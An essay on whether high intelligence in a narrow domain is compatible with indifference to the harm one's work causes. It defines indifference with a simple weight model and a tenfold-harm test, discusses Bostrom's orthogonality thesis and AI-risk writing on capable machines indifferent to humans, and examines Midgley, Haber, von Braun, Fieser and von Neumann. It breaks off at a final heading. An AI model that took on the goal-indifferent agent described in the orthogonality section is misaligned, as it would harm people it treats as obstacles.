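# Whether high intelligence in a narrow domain is compatible with indifference to the consequences of one's work

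## What the question asks and what counts as indifference

Moral psychology and moral philosophy both address whether high intelligence in a narrow domain is compatible with indifference to the consequences of one's work. The question is whether excelling at one kind of problem, such as function theory, rocket design or protein structure, brings with it any concern for how the work affects others. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence also ask this, because many people hope that machines will become more benign as they become more capable.

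Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, begins with thirteen famous scientists and mathematicians. Their politics ran from the left (J. Robert Oppenheimer) to the right (John von Neumann), and their conduct varied at least as much. Armstrong calls Darwin very humanitarian, and Einstein too, outside his private life. He calls the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral, Thomas Edison commercially belligerent and Isaac Newton vindictive. He remarks that few scientists ever get the chance to do real evil, but names four who did: the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, the physicist Philipp Lenard, Ted Kaczynski, who gave up mathematics and sent bombs by post, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime germ-weapons unit. Armstrong concludes that the ethics of such people "are not strongly impacted by their high intelligence",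 but he says that the examples only "hint" at this, that intelligence and ethics vary independently "to some extent", and that many other scientists held the conventional views of their time.

The list shows a wide range, but it mixes several different things. Newton's grudges had nothing to do with how his physics affected people, and Kaczynski did not use his mathematics to kill. Only one of Armstrong's labels, "amoral" for von Braun, comes close to describing indifference to the effects of one's own work, and one adjective cannot show that the description fits. Sorting such cases requires defining ability and, more carefully, concern.

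### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Narrow-domain ability is excellence at one kind of problem, whatever the person's ability at other kinds. General intelligence is the shared component that tests of many kinds of reasoning measure. People who do well on verbal puzzles, for example, tend to do well on number series and spatial tasks too. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals, whatever the goals are.

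A person can have a rare ability in a narrow domain without much general intelligence or instrumental rationality. Some calendar calculators can name the weekday of almost any date within seconds, yet score low on tests of general reasoning and need help with shopping or travel. Their skill does little to help them arrange their lives. A research chemist's abilities are far less uneven. She can usually work out what a compound will do to a human liver if she thinks about it, so a lack of intelligence will seldom explain why she did not.

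The philosophical literature mostly uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and Armstrong remarks that "efficiency" would have been a better word. Both deliberately use a meaning that leaves out good sense about ends. In everyday speech the word carries some approval. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post about Bostrom's later book, says that people like to think wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence. Including good sense about ends in the definition would settle the question before any cases were examined, while the instrumental meaning leaves it open.

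### Foresight, weight and action

A person who is concerned about the consequences of their work foresees its effects on others, gives those effects some weight, and acts accordingly. An indifferent person foresees the effects, or easily could, but gives them little or no weight. This includes a chemist who does not know what is in a toxicology report only because he did not care enough to open it.

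Indifference is different from ignorance. If no report of the harm exists and no competent colleague would have suspected it, the person could not have foreseen it, and we cannot learn from the case how much weight they would have given it. For the same reason, a chess program is a poor example of indifference. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's joke about how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works against the idea that skill turns into kindness by itself, but a chess program has no representation of hungry people, so it has nothing to disregard.

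Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who foresees a consequence but gives it no weight. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He knows that agony on a Tuesday will hurt, but he chooses it over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and asks the reader to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he may predict and plan flawlessly. The man disregards his own pain, but someone could also clearly foresee harm to other people and ignore it when planning.

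A malicious person and an indifferent person both foresee the harm, but the malicious person wants it, while the indifferent person would be just as content if nobody got hurt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied this distinction to machines, arguing that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", because people may be in the way of something it wants. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

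A person acting from conviction foresees the harm, gives it real weight and judges it justified, perhaps because a war must end or a famine is coming. That judgement may be dreadful, but it is still a judgement about the harm, which the indifferent person never makes. A person can also care about the harm without acting differently, like an engineer who sleeps badly and writes anguished letters but still delivers the drawings on time.

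A small piece of notation keeps these apart. Let H stand for the harm a person foresees, w for the weight the person gives to each unit of it, and B for everything that speaks in favour of the work in the person's own eyes, including pay, curiosity and the good it may do. Someone who acts on these quantities goes ahead when

B > w × H.

A person who is ignorant of the harm expects none, so H is zero whatever the value of w. An indifferent person gives harm little or no weight, so w is at or near zero. A malicious person counts harm as a reason in favour, so w is negative. A person acting from conviction gives harm substantial weight but believes the benefit is greater, so B exceeds w × H. A person whose concern changes nothing carries on even though w × H exceeds B.

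### A test: ten times the harm

Nobody can observe w directly, and people who have done harm tend to describe their motives favorably. One practical test is whether the person would have worked differently if the foreseeable harm had been ten times larger.

Two invented chemists, Marta and Jonas, make the same pesticide, and both have read a forecast that it will poison about 20 farm workers a year. Marta makes it because it protects a crop that feeds a region close to famine. Jonas makes it because the molecule is notoriously hard to synthesise and he has found an elegant route. Each has reasons to continue worth 100 units, but one poisoning counts against continuing as one unit for Marta and a hundredth of a unit for Jonas. At 20 poisonings a year, the harm counts as 20 units for her and 0.2 for him, so both continue. If the forecast rose to 200, the harm would count as 200 units for Marta,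 and she would stop or look for another molecule. It would count as only 2 for Jonas, who would change nothing unless the forecast passed 10,000 poisonings a year.

Jonas's weight is not exactly zero, and few real people's would be, so the definition includes the phrase "little or no weight." The test makes that phrase somewhat more precise by counting people as indifferent if a tenfold increase would not change their plans. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a larger one would set a stricter standard for calling someone indifferent.

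| State | Foresight of the harm | Weight given to it | Likely response to ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Present, or easy to obtain | Little or none | Works as before |
| Ignorance | Absent, and not easy to obtain | Unknown | The test does not apply |
| Malice | Present | Negative: the harm is a gain | Works as before, or harder |
| Conviction | Present | Substantial, but less than the cause | Stops or changes course, unless the cause is worth still more |
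| Concern that changes nothing | Present | Substantial | May work as before, in greater distress |

The last column shows that several states can produce the answer "works as before", so the test does not always isolate indifference. Reducing the harm usually reveals malice, because a malicious person is disappointed and an indifferent one does not notice. Conviction is harder to distinguish. If Marta thought her pesticide would save a million lives, 200 poisonings would not stop her either, and she would look just like Jonas. Changing the benefit separates the two cases. If they learned that the famine was not coming, Marta would lose her reason to go on, but Jonas would still finish the synthesis.

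Coercion can also hide how much weight a person gives to harm. Armstrong observes that someone with a gun to their head will put great effort into the minute details of another person's plan. The threat does not change their intelligence, and it need not change how much they care about the victims. Armstrong also considers the employee who designs weapons, or organises the logistics of a genocide, for the money. A salary is a much weaker explanation for doing such work than a threat of death. If the pay is ordinary and the person could find other work, continuing through a tenfold rise in harm is good evidence that they gave the harm very little weight.

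The comparison also has to hold the chemist's own risks fixed and change only what happens to other people. Harm ten times as great often brings a scandal or a prosecution, and an indifferent chemist may well stop to protect himself.

These questions are about what a person would have done in different circumstances, so the evidence will be indirect. Sometimes the forecast did get worse while the work was under way, and the record shows what the person did next. Sometimes the person readily redesigned the work for cost or prestige but never for safety. It also helps to know whether the person asked about casualties. If the record contains none of this evidence, nobody knows whether the person was indifferent.

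### Possible, likely or ruled out

Someone might say "brilliant people can be indifferent" to state a fact, to express a suspicion about brilliant people in general, or to answer a person who thinks brilliance is a safeguard against indifference. These are different claims that need different evidence.

The possibility claim is that high ability and indifference can occur together. One clear case is enough to establish it, but that case requires proof of the ability, proof that the person foresaw the harm or easily could have, and some sign that the harm mattered little to them. Proof that the person did harm is not enough, because people also do harm out of ignorance or conviction.

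The tendency claim is that ability and concern are correlated to some degree, either positively, with abler people caring more, or negatively. Single cases hardly bear on it, because anyone who looks will find a few brilliant people who behaved terribly and a few who behaved admirably. Testing the claim takes data on a population, with measures of ability and concern for everyone in it, including the people nobody writes biographies about. Armstrong's remark that ethics are "not strongly impacted" by intelligence is a tendency claim, and thirteen famous names chosen for their variety give only a hint that it is true.

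The guarantee claim says that high enough ability ensures concern. One counterexample refutes it, and the case that establishes the possibility claim is such a counterexample. But if the guarantee claim states no threshold, a defender can always reply that the person in the counterexample was not able enough and that concern appears at a higher level of ability. It is therefore fair to ask defenders where the threshold lies and what kind of ability they mean. A counterexample from pure mathematics refutes a guarantee about narrow-domain ability, but it is weaker evidence against a guarantee about instrumental rationality, since a superb mathematician may plan his own life badly.

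An invented population shows how the claims fit together. Suppose that of 1,000 highly able researchers 900 show concern and 100 are indifferent, while of 1,000 less able ones 700 show concern and 300 are indifferent. The standard correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no traits is the difference between the cross-products of the table, divided by the square root of the product of its row and column totals:

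(900 × 300 − 100 × 700) / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 1,600 × 400) = 0.25.

On this measure, 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The tendency claim is therefore true here, and the direction is hopeful, since abler researchers tend to care more about the consequences of their work. The hundred who are able but indifferent make the possibility claim true and the guarantee claim false. They are not typical of able researchers, but someone who relied on the correlation alone would not expect to meet them.

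Claims about every possible mind are even more vulnerable to counterexamples than claims about every person. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, supposes that a mind's design involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, which allows at least 2 to the power of 1,000,000,000 designs. A statement about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a statement that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. The universal statement is therefore harder to establish, though the count does not prove any particular statement, and the entry allows that most minds might still share a property.

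### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement in this area is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about minds in general, artificial ones above all. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If it were intelligent enough, it could foresee exactly what its counting would do to the islanders, but it would be indifferent in the sense defined above, because their welfare would matter to it only where it helped or hindered the count.

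The thesis is a possibility claim. In Arbital's wording, it states that "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", which leaves open what human engineers will want to build. If it is true, the guarantee claim is false for minds in general. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* contrasts it with "inevitablist" views, such as the belief that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. Arbital also distinguishes a strong form, on which such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and pursuing a strange goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Neither form specifies how common such agents are.

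Defenders of the thesis qualify it further. Armstrong argues only that high-intelligence agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal. He writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals too complicated for any agent to handle, and he declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination may be logically possible and still be very hard to build. Philosophers dispute even this modest version, mostly over whether a mind could fully understand morality and remain unmoved by it.

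Bostrom illustrates the orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal in the geometric sense, which means they meet at a right angle. This does not imply that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Much of the confusion about the thesis comes from its name, because in statistics people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Read that way, the thesis becomes a claim about tendencies, that knowing an agent is brilliant tells you nothing about what it wants. But variables plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated. If you plot people's heights and weights, the points cluster along a rising slope because tall people tend to be heavier, though a short, very heavy person remains possible.

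Bostrom and Armstrong partly invited the misreading of the orthogonality thesis as a claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals", and Armstrong's abstract calls the two "independent of each other". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises other phrases in the two papers, such as Armstrong's "extremely little constraint", and argues that readers slide from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely or nearly certain. The post's author also ran two informal polls. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 picked options that described theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no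 strict logical implication", and an early comment may have swayed the second poll, so the author guesses only that between 20 and 80 per cent of readers in that community hold the statistical reading. Some of those who replied doubted that the confusion was common among specialists. One admitted having had a vague idea of near-zero correlation from the word "orthogonality" until the post distinguished the two readings.

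Critics of the thesis have since started from this distinction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip-maker is a possible mind, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that realistic training and competition would leave such a goal in place. It fully accepts the first and disputes the second. Moving from "a brilliant chemist could be indifferent" to "brilliant chemists care no more than anyone else" confuses the same two kinds of claim, and no argument about possible minds can show whether the second statement is true.

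## Scientists whose work did harm, sorted by what they knew and cared about

Letters and court testimony can often show how good a scientist was and what they knew of the harm. It is harder to tell how much they cared, because most of those who explained themselves did so after the harm became public, so some of the verdicts below are much more certain than others. Each verdict covers one person and one harm, so Thomas Midgley has two.

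### Midgley's two inventions

Midgley ran the General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that looked for a way to prevent knocking, the uncontrolled burning of fuel that limits a petrol engine's power. In December 1921 his group found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented it, and a year later the New York section of the American Chemical Society gave him a medal. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, writes that lead was not technically the best of the group's candidates, but a cent's worth treated a gallon. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

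Midgley had plenty of warning. Scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale wrote to him and to his superior, Charles Kettering, about the danger. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. The US Public Health Service asked whether leaded petrol might be a serious menace to public health, and the question reached Midgley. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, an online chemistry text, he replied on 30 December 1922 that the companies had considered the problem very seriously, but nobody had taken any experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Midgley and three of his laboratory colleagues spent that winter recovering from lead poisoning.

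He therefore knew firsthand what the concentrated liquid did to people who handled it. The effect on the public of small amounts of lead in exhaust was still uncertain, but the definition of indifference includes people who could easily have found out, and General Motors could afford the experiments. It did pay the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, under a contract that let the company control the results and when they were released. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician known for studying industrial lead poisoning, was among the study's critics, who pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

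Meanwhile, by Kovarik's count, seven workers died at the Dayton laboratory and a DuPont plant between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. An August report by the Tetraethyl Lead Committee (1924) has chapters on detailed case histories, autopsies and the number of poisonings. In late October five more men died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, where poisoned workers had been snatching at imaginary insects.

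On 30 October Midgley met the press. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute, and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. When reporters pressed him, he admitted two deaths at Dayton that April and said that more than 50 workers there had been under observation. He again blamed the danger on "carelessness of the men" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). The following spring he told the American Chemical Society that science knew of no other material that would do the job, although his own laboratory had found several.

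This comes close to a natural version of the tenfold test, since the deaths multiplied over a few months and Midgley's support for the product did not weaken. But his performance with the liquid, so soon after being ill, may mean he sincerely believed that brief contact was safe, which would be a mistake about the harm rather than indifference to it. The Public Health Service concluded in 1926 that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public. It is also unclear how much say Midgley had over conditions at the Standard Oil refinery, where visiting DuPont engineers had found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate" a month before the deaths. He knew of the danger to the workers and was probably indifferent to them, mainly judging by how readily he blamed the dead. As for the public, the safest criticism is that he began selling the product before anyone had done the experiments.

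Midgley should be judged differently for his other famous invention. In the late 1920s household refrigerators used coolants such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia, which could poison a family if a pipe leaked. Midgley and his colleagues proposed a chlorofluorocarbon, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that was not flammable and was safe to breathe in small amounts. In 1930 he demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. In 1974, thirty years after his death, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits off chlorine that destroys ozone. No competent colleague in 1930 would have suspected this, and Midgley had no report warning him of it.

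That makes the second case one of ignorance, and the verdict is about as secure as such a verdict can be. The global scale of the damage to the ozone layer is not evidence of how much Midgley cared. A scientist can also learn of the harm partway through a career. Contakes and Jashinsky (2016), in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, give the example of Bruno Tesch, whom they do not blame for helping to develop the pesticide Zyklon B when nobody could have foreseen its use in gas chambers. Later he ran a firm that supplied it to the death camps, and he went on supplying them after he learned what they did with it. A tribunal sentenced him to death after the war.

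### Fritz Haber and the chlorine at Ypres

The German chemist Fritz Haber was unquestionably able, and he meant his weapon to do harm. In 1909 he laid the groundwork for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, a process on which artificial fertiliser depends. Friedrich and Hoffmann (2016), in *Clara Haber, nee Immerwahr (1870-1915)*, cite estimates that two sevenths of humanity could not survive without it. Germany also used the process to make explosives in the First World War. When the armies became stuck in their trenches, Haber persuaded the German military leadership to try a chemical weapon, and on 22 April 1915 German forces released a cloud of chlorine at Ypres in Belgium. On 1 May he gave a party at his house to celebrate the attack and his promotion to captain.

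Haber argued at length that the harm done by gas was justified, though his party after a gas attack makes him look indifferent to the victims. According to Contakes and Jashinsky, he argued that Germany's cause was just and that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner. He put this case to colleagues who included the later Nobel laureates James Franck, Otto Hahn and Hermann Staudinger. His maxim was "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland." He also made technical arguments about international law, because the Hague Convention of 1907 outlawed poisoned projectiles.

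All this fits conviction better than indifference. But Haber was trying to recruit these colleagues, and he would have needed arguments even if he cared nothing for the victims. He may also have cared a great deal about some people and hardly at all about others. In December 1914 an accident at his institute killed Otto Sackur, a young chemist working on a military project. Friedrich and Hoffmann describe Haber gasping for air in a co-worker's arms, and he then halted explosives research at the institute. His arguments for gas, by contrast, accepted the deaths of soldiers in exchange for a shorter war.

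Conviction still fits him best, though this classification is only moderately certain. His maxim implies that he would not have built the weapon without a war, but it is his own account of himself and may not be reliable.

Many popular accounts also draw on the story of Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, a fellow chemist and the first woman to earn a doctorate from the University of Breslau. On the night of the party she shot herself with his army pistol. In the familiar version she died in protest against gas warfare, and GDCh's *Biography of Clara Immerwahr*, a page from the German Chemical Society, still says that she publicly called the development of poison gas a "perversion of science". Friedrich and Hoffmann traced the phrase to a 1967 biography of Haber by Morris Goran, who gave no source for it, and they suspect that Goran wrote it himself. A popular book by Gerit von Leitner in 1993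 then made Immerwahr famous as a pacifist. *Haber at 150* (2019) criticizes the book for also fixing Haber's public image as a warmonger, despite two scholarly biographies.

Some evidence supports the view that Immerwahr's suicide was a protest. Her cousin Paul Krassa recalled in 1957 that she had visited his wife shortly before her death and spoken of the gruesome effects of the gas, which she had seen in tests on animals. James Franck said in 1958 that the part her husband, Fritz Haber, played in chemical warfare surely had an effect on her suicide. But Krassa thought other causes might have played a part, and Franck added that Haber had made an immense effort to reconcile his political and human views with hers.

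The evidence on the other side is more varied. Immerwahr wrote in a 1909 letter that her marriage was destroying her. Four months before she died, she wrote to a former colleague of Haber's that she wanted to be useful to her country and knew too little about foreign affairs to discuss the politics of the war. The principal of her son's school remembered her coming to tell him about the success at Ypres. Hermann Lütge, the institute's mechanic, said that she had been proud of Haber's war work, and that on the night of the party she had caught him with Charlotte Nathan, later his second wife. Nathan denied having been at the party.

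Friedrich and Hoffmann conclude that there were several causes, including an unhappy marriage, Haber's affairs, the deaths of her two closest friends in science and the war itself. Friedrich works at the institute named after Haber, which is a possible source of bias, but the article lists the testimony on both sides. Much of that testimony dates from about forty years after the event, so the question will probably stay open.

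Whether Haber's wife objected to his work matters less for judging his state of mind than the fame of the question suggests. If she objected, he heard her and carried on, as he would have done whether he was convinced the work was right or indifferent to its consequences. Franck's remark that Haber tried to reconcile their views is more useful, since a man who saw nothing to argue about would hardly have tried.

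### Wernher von Braun and the prisoners at Mittelwerk

Von Braun is the main candidate for indifference. He led the development of the V-2, the ballistic missile Germany fired at Allied cities, and later of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. His biographer Michael Neufeld ranks him as the most important rocket engineer of the twentieth century, but told Tedeschi, in *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, that plenty of people were as good or better at inventing hardware. Von Braun was unusually good at running very large engineering projects. He had 400 people under him at 25 and 5,000 at 30. Running projects that size requires attention to where workers and materials come from, so he can't have been absorbed only in technical problems.

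Concentration camp prisoners made up part of the V-2's workforce. After a British air raid on the research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler and the SS leader Heinrich Himmler moved production to an underground factory, the Mittelwerk. Prisoners from the nearby Dora camp worked there, and thousands died in the V-2 programme. Von Braun visited the factory at least a dozen times. In 1969 he told a West German court that in late 1943 he had walked through the tunnels where the prisoners slept. Neufeld reports in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis* (2019) that von Braun admitted conditions underground were terrible. He never admitted to seeing bodies or to receiving the sabotage reports that led to hangings.

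Letters show that von Braun did more than visit. *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003) prints one he wrote on 15 August 1944 to Albin Sawatzki, who ran the technical side of the factory. Von Braun writes that he has been to Buchenwald to look for suitable prisoners and has arranged with the commandant to transfer them to the Mittelwerk to build test equipment. Most of the letter is about floor space. He gives the dimensions of a workshop that is too small, complains of rivalry between foremen, and wants the equipment ready by 1 September. Near the end he proposes some privileges, perhaps civilian clothes, for a French physics professor among the prisoners, to make him more willing to work independently.

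On its face, the letter is very strong evidence of indifference. Von Braun treats the prisoners in it as skilled labour, and even his kindness to the professor is meant to serve a production target. But the professor, Charles Sadron, wrote in a 1947 memoir that von Braun took "an almost generous attitude" towards him, expressed regret at his condition and offered him a place in the laboratory. Sadron refused, and later learned that von Braun had still tried several times to improve his conditions. Neufeld calls this by far the most exculpatory evidence that anyone has found.

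In his half of the exchange, Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who worked under von Braun in both countries, recalls von Braun saying in 1944 that the sight of the professor in the camp had angered him and that he would try to do something. Stuhlinger says the plan was to form a group of prisoner scientists at the Mittelwerk and later move them to better conditions at Peenemünde. On this reading, von Braun wrote about output in the letter because a plea for mercy would have been useless and dangerous. Neufeld replies that the letter never mentions Peenemünde, that von Braun must have known he could not take prisoners out of SS custody, and that Stuhlinger's memories are almost sixty years old and come from a friend with a reputation to defend. He adds that good intentions would not change what von Braun did. If the transfer went ahead, which Neufeld thinks probable but not proven, von Braun had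 helped send men to Dora.

Even on the kindest reading, his sympathy extended only to a few fellow scientists. There is no sign that he tried to help the other prisoners, although he could not have helped them much. The Gestapo had arrested him in March 1944 and held him for ten days, and Neufeld accepts that protest would have been dangerous by then. But fear does not explain his enthusiasm. Neufeld stresses that he worked day and night for the programme, even after his arrest, and did not want to leave.

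Von Braun's earlier choices were freer. He joined the Nazi Party in 1937, when refusing might have damaged his career, and became an SS officer in 1940, when in Neufeld's view he could probably have found an excuse. Neufeld finds little interest in race theory and no antisemitism in him, but he does find an obsession, dating from von Braun's teens, with travelling into space himself. He sums up the whole course of events by saying that von Braun "sleepwalked into a Faustian bargain". *Free Agent*, a text on a personal website, quotes von Braun saying of 1932 that he and his friends "felt no moral scruples" about how others might use their rockets and wondered only how best to get money out of the army. The quotation is second-hand, but it agrees with the biography.

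The programme had no camp prisoners when von Braun could most easily have left it, and by the time he saw them, leaving had become dangerous. The tenfold test can only be applied to a moment when he both knew of the harm and was free to act, and there is hardly such a moment in the record.

His behaviour after the war, when he could tell the truth without risking death, helps a little. In interviews and memoirs of the 1950s he left the prisoners out or mentioned them in passing, and he hid his SS rank with the help of the US Army, which kept the records secret. In letters from the 1960s and 1970s he expressed some remorse. Neufeld considers that better than nothing, but finds no great sense of guilt in it and no acceptance of responsibility. In *Free Agent*, he also tells the writer Arthur C. Clarke that he had only suspected what went on in the camps, could have found out, did not, and despised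 himself for it. Not wanting to know would closely fit the definition of indifference, but it is hard to believe that someone who had walked through the tunnels only suspected.

Von Braun seems to have been indifferent to the prisoners as a group, but to have had some concern for individuals whom he recognised as colleagues. This reading is reasonably secure, and better supported than the view that he was ignorant or malicious. The serious alternative is that he felt more than he dared to show, as Stuhlinger believed. Neufeld rejects the stereotypes of space hero and Nazi villain, and calls him an opportunist, though not entirely without principles.

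### Louis Fieser and the inventor's role

Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, led the team that invented napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to whatever it burns. He had volunteered for the project in 1941. A colleague reported in 1949 that he did more work than anyone else in the department. Decades after the invention, when photographs of burned Vietnamese civilians had made napalm notorious, he said in his defence that he had not foreseen such uses and that judging them was not his job.

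The claim about foresight holds only for the start of Fieser's work. Contakes and Jashinsky accept that in 1941, before the United States entered the war, Fieser could hardly have predicted that America would use napalm on enemy civilians. But Germany had already dropped incendiaries on Warsaw and London, and Britain was bombing German cities. They place his work on a range of possible projects, from burning diseased livestock to making bombs that spray fire at the height of a child. His research began with general military uses and moved towards weapons for burning housing and whole cities.

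By the later stages of the napalm work, Fieser must have known its purpose. The army tested napalm in Utah on mock German and Japanese houses with furniture inside and children's toys on the floor. Fieser designed a 17.5-gram incendiary for a plan to release bats over Japanese cities, where they would roost in wooden houses and set them alight. Doan-Nguyen, in *Napalm, Birthed in Harvard's Basement*, went through Fieser's papers and rarely found a moral doubt. One exception was about poison gas, which Fieser thought inhumane, but he wrote that he "swallowed my personal feelings" and recruited a group to work on it anyway.

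Fieser's claim about the inventor's role applies whether or not the inventor foresaw the harm. In 1967 he said that a man who makes a rifle is not responsible if somebody shoots the President with it, and that he himself felt no guilt about his work on napalm and would do it again. He told the *New York Times* that helping to develop napalm did not make him any more qualified to comment on its morality. Science History Institute's *Louis Fieser and Mary Fieser* quotes him as saying he had "no right to judge the morality" of it.

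Fieser claims here that a chemist knows about gels but has no special knowledge of war or ethics, and that in a democracy, elected leaders should decide how the army uses its weapons. Someone can hold both views and still hate what the weapon does, just as a judge can enforce a law that she would vote to repeal. Believing that someone else should weigh the harm is different from indifference, which means giving the harm no weight whoever decides.

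The tenfold test cannot distinguish the two kinds of chemist, because both keep working. It helps to ask whether the chemist wants anyone else to stop the harm, since an indifferent one would not mind either way. In 1973, late in his life, Fieser said he would be the first to suggest outlawing the use of napalm against people, and he urged President Nixon to seek an international agreement against it. So by then at least, he gave the harm some weight, although he left it out of his account of an inventor's responsibilities.

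The argument is obviously weak in Fieser's case. Unlike a rifle maker, who does not know whom the rifle will shoot, Fieser helped to fit a weapon to a particular target, houses in Japanese cities, and that choice was part of his work as a chemist. Contakes and Jashinsky reject his disclaimer for much the same reason, arguing that he developed a weapon whose harms anyone could anticipate.

The chairman of Dow Chemical, which made napalm during the Vietnam War, at first made a similar disclaimer, describing the company as a supplier that should not decide military policy. Its president, Ted Doan, later said that Dow had made its own moral judgement in favour of the war and would answer for it if history proved it wrong. He told protesters that he would do all he could to end the contract if they could prove that napalm was falling mainly on civilians. At least one protester wondered whether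 any proof would have satisfied him. But Doan did name a level of harm at which he would try to stop, while Fieser's view of his own role gave him no reason to look for one.

Fieser's wartime work is best classed as conviction, because he wanted to help his country resist an aggressor and considered napalm morally preferable to gas. This classification is only moderately secure, since he left little record of any deliberation. His later refusal to judge shows how a man who was not wholly indifferent could work exactly as an indifferent one would, but it does not show that he was indifferent.

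### Von Neumann's advice to Feynman

John von Neumann shows that a person can foresee danger in detail without feeling any duty to prevent it. Ellenberg (2025), in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, credits him with reshaping mathematics, physics and computer science within two decades. During the war he worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, where the physicist Richard Feynman was a junior colleague. Futility Closet, a website of historical curiosities, reproduces a story Feynman later told about a walk there. The physicist Hans Bethe was worrying aloud about some social problem, and von Neumann answered that he felt no responsibility for such problems because he had been born into the world and had not made it.

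The reason von Neumann gave holds for poverty or an old border dispute, but not for the atomic bomb, which he was helping to make. Feynman does not say which problem they were discussing, and he quotes von Neumann only approximately ("something like that"), so it would be unfair to assume that von Neumann meant to excuse his own work.

Ten years later, as a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann published *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), which argues that the world is entering a crisis because inventions now act on the scale of the whole planet, while nations are still small and quarrelsome. Nuclear weapons are only one of his examples. He notes that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that another fifteen degrees would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. He expects that people will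 learn to change the climate on purpose, for instance by spreading dark material on ice, and that the same knowledge will allow kinds of climatic warfare that nobody has yet imagined. He writes that people will exploit such things once they become possible.

He then considers and rejects a ban on the dangerous technologies. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long. A ban would also have to be worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the nations had already settled their conflicts. He thinks abolishing war would be better, but doubts that the horror of the last war will endure. He is left with a long series of small, correct decisions and new political arrangements whose form he does not try to predict. He closes by naming the qualities the task requires: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He does not include concern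 for other people or ask what the inventors of such weapons owe to anyone.

Von Neumann clearly foresaw the harm, and he seems to have given it weight. He called the possibilities "awful" and looked for ways of avoiding them, which he would have had little reason to do if mass death meant nothing to him. At Los Alamos he denied having a duty to act, but a person can deny that and still wish the harm would not happen. He may not have meant the denial, either. Feynman said that what he later read about von Neumann's life gave him the impression that von Neumann had felt perpetually responsible. Von Neumann should therefore be classed as not indifferent, although nobody can be sure how far he felt bound to act.

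Feynman took the remark as advice. He called his version "active irresponsibility" and said it had made him a very happy man. It had to be active because people kept telling him what his duties were, and he joked that at a university one had to watch out constantly to avoid helping anybody. Bethe confirms that Feynman was somehow proud of this and that after the war he stayed out of the efforts by Bethe and others to explain atomic weapons to the public and push the government towards sensible policies. Bethe still approved, since he thought that only a small fraction of scientists should take on such work and that some of the best should simply do science.

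Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, said that Feynman had inspired him to be irresponsible too. He thought questions of good and bad should go to people who understood human relations and suffering better than he did, a reason that resembles Fieser's claim about competence. He could imagine nothing worse than having to decide whether an innovation was good or bad.

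Feynman thus turned von Neumann's remark about the world's problems into a rule about how to spend his time. The rule does not show that he was indifferent to the harm his work did, since his stories about it concern committees and public causes, and declining to sit on a committee hurts few people. Bethe's defence of the rule also assumes that somebody else is worrying about those problems.

### Teichmüller and Ishii

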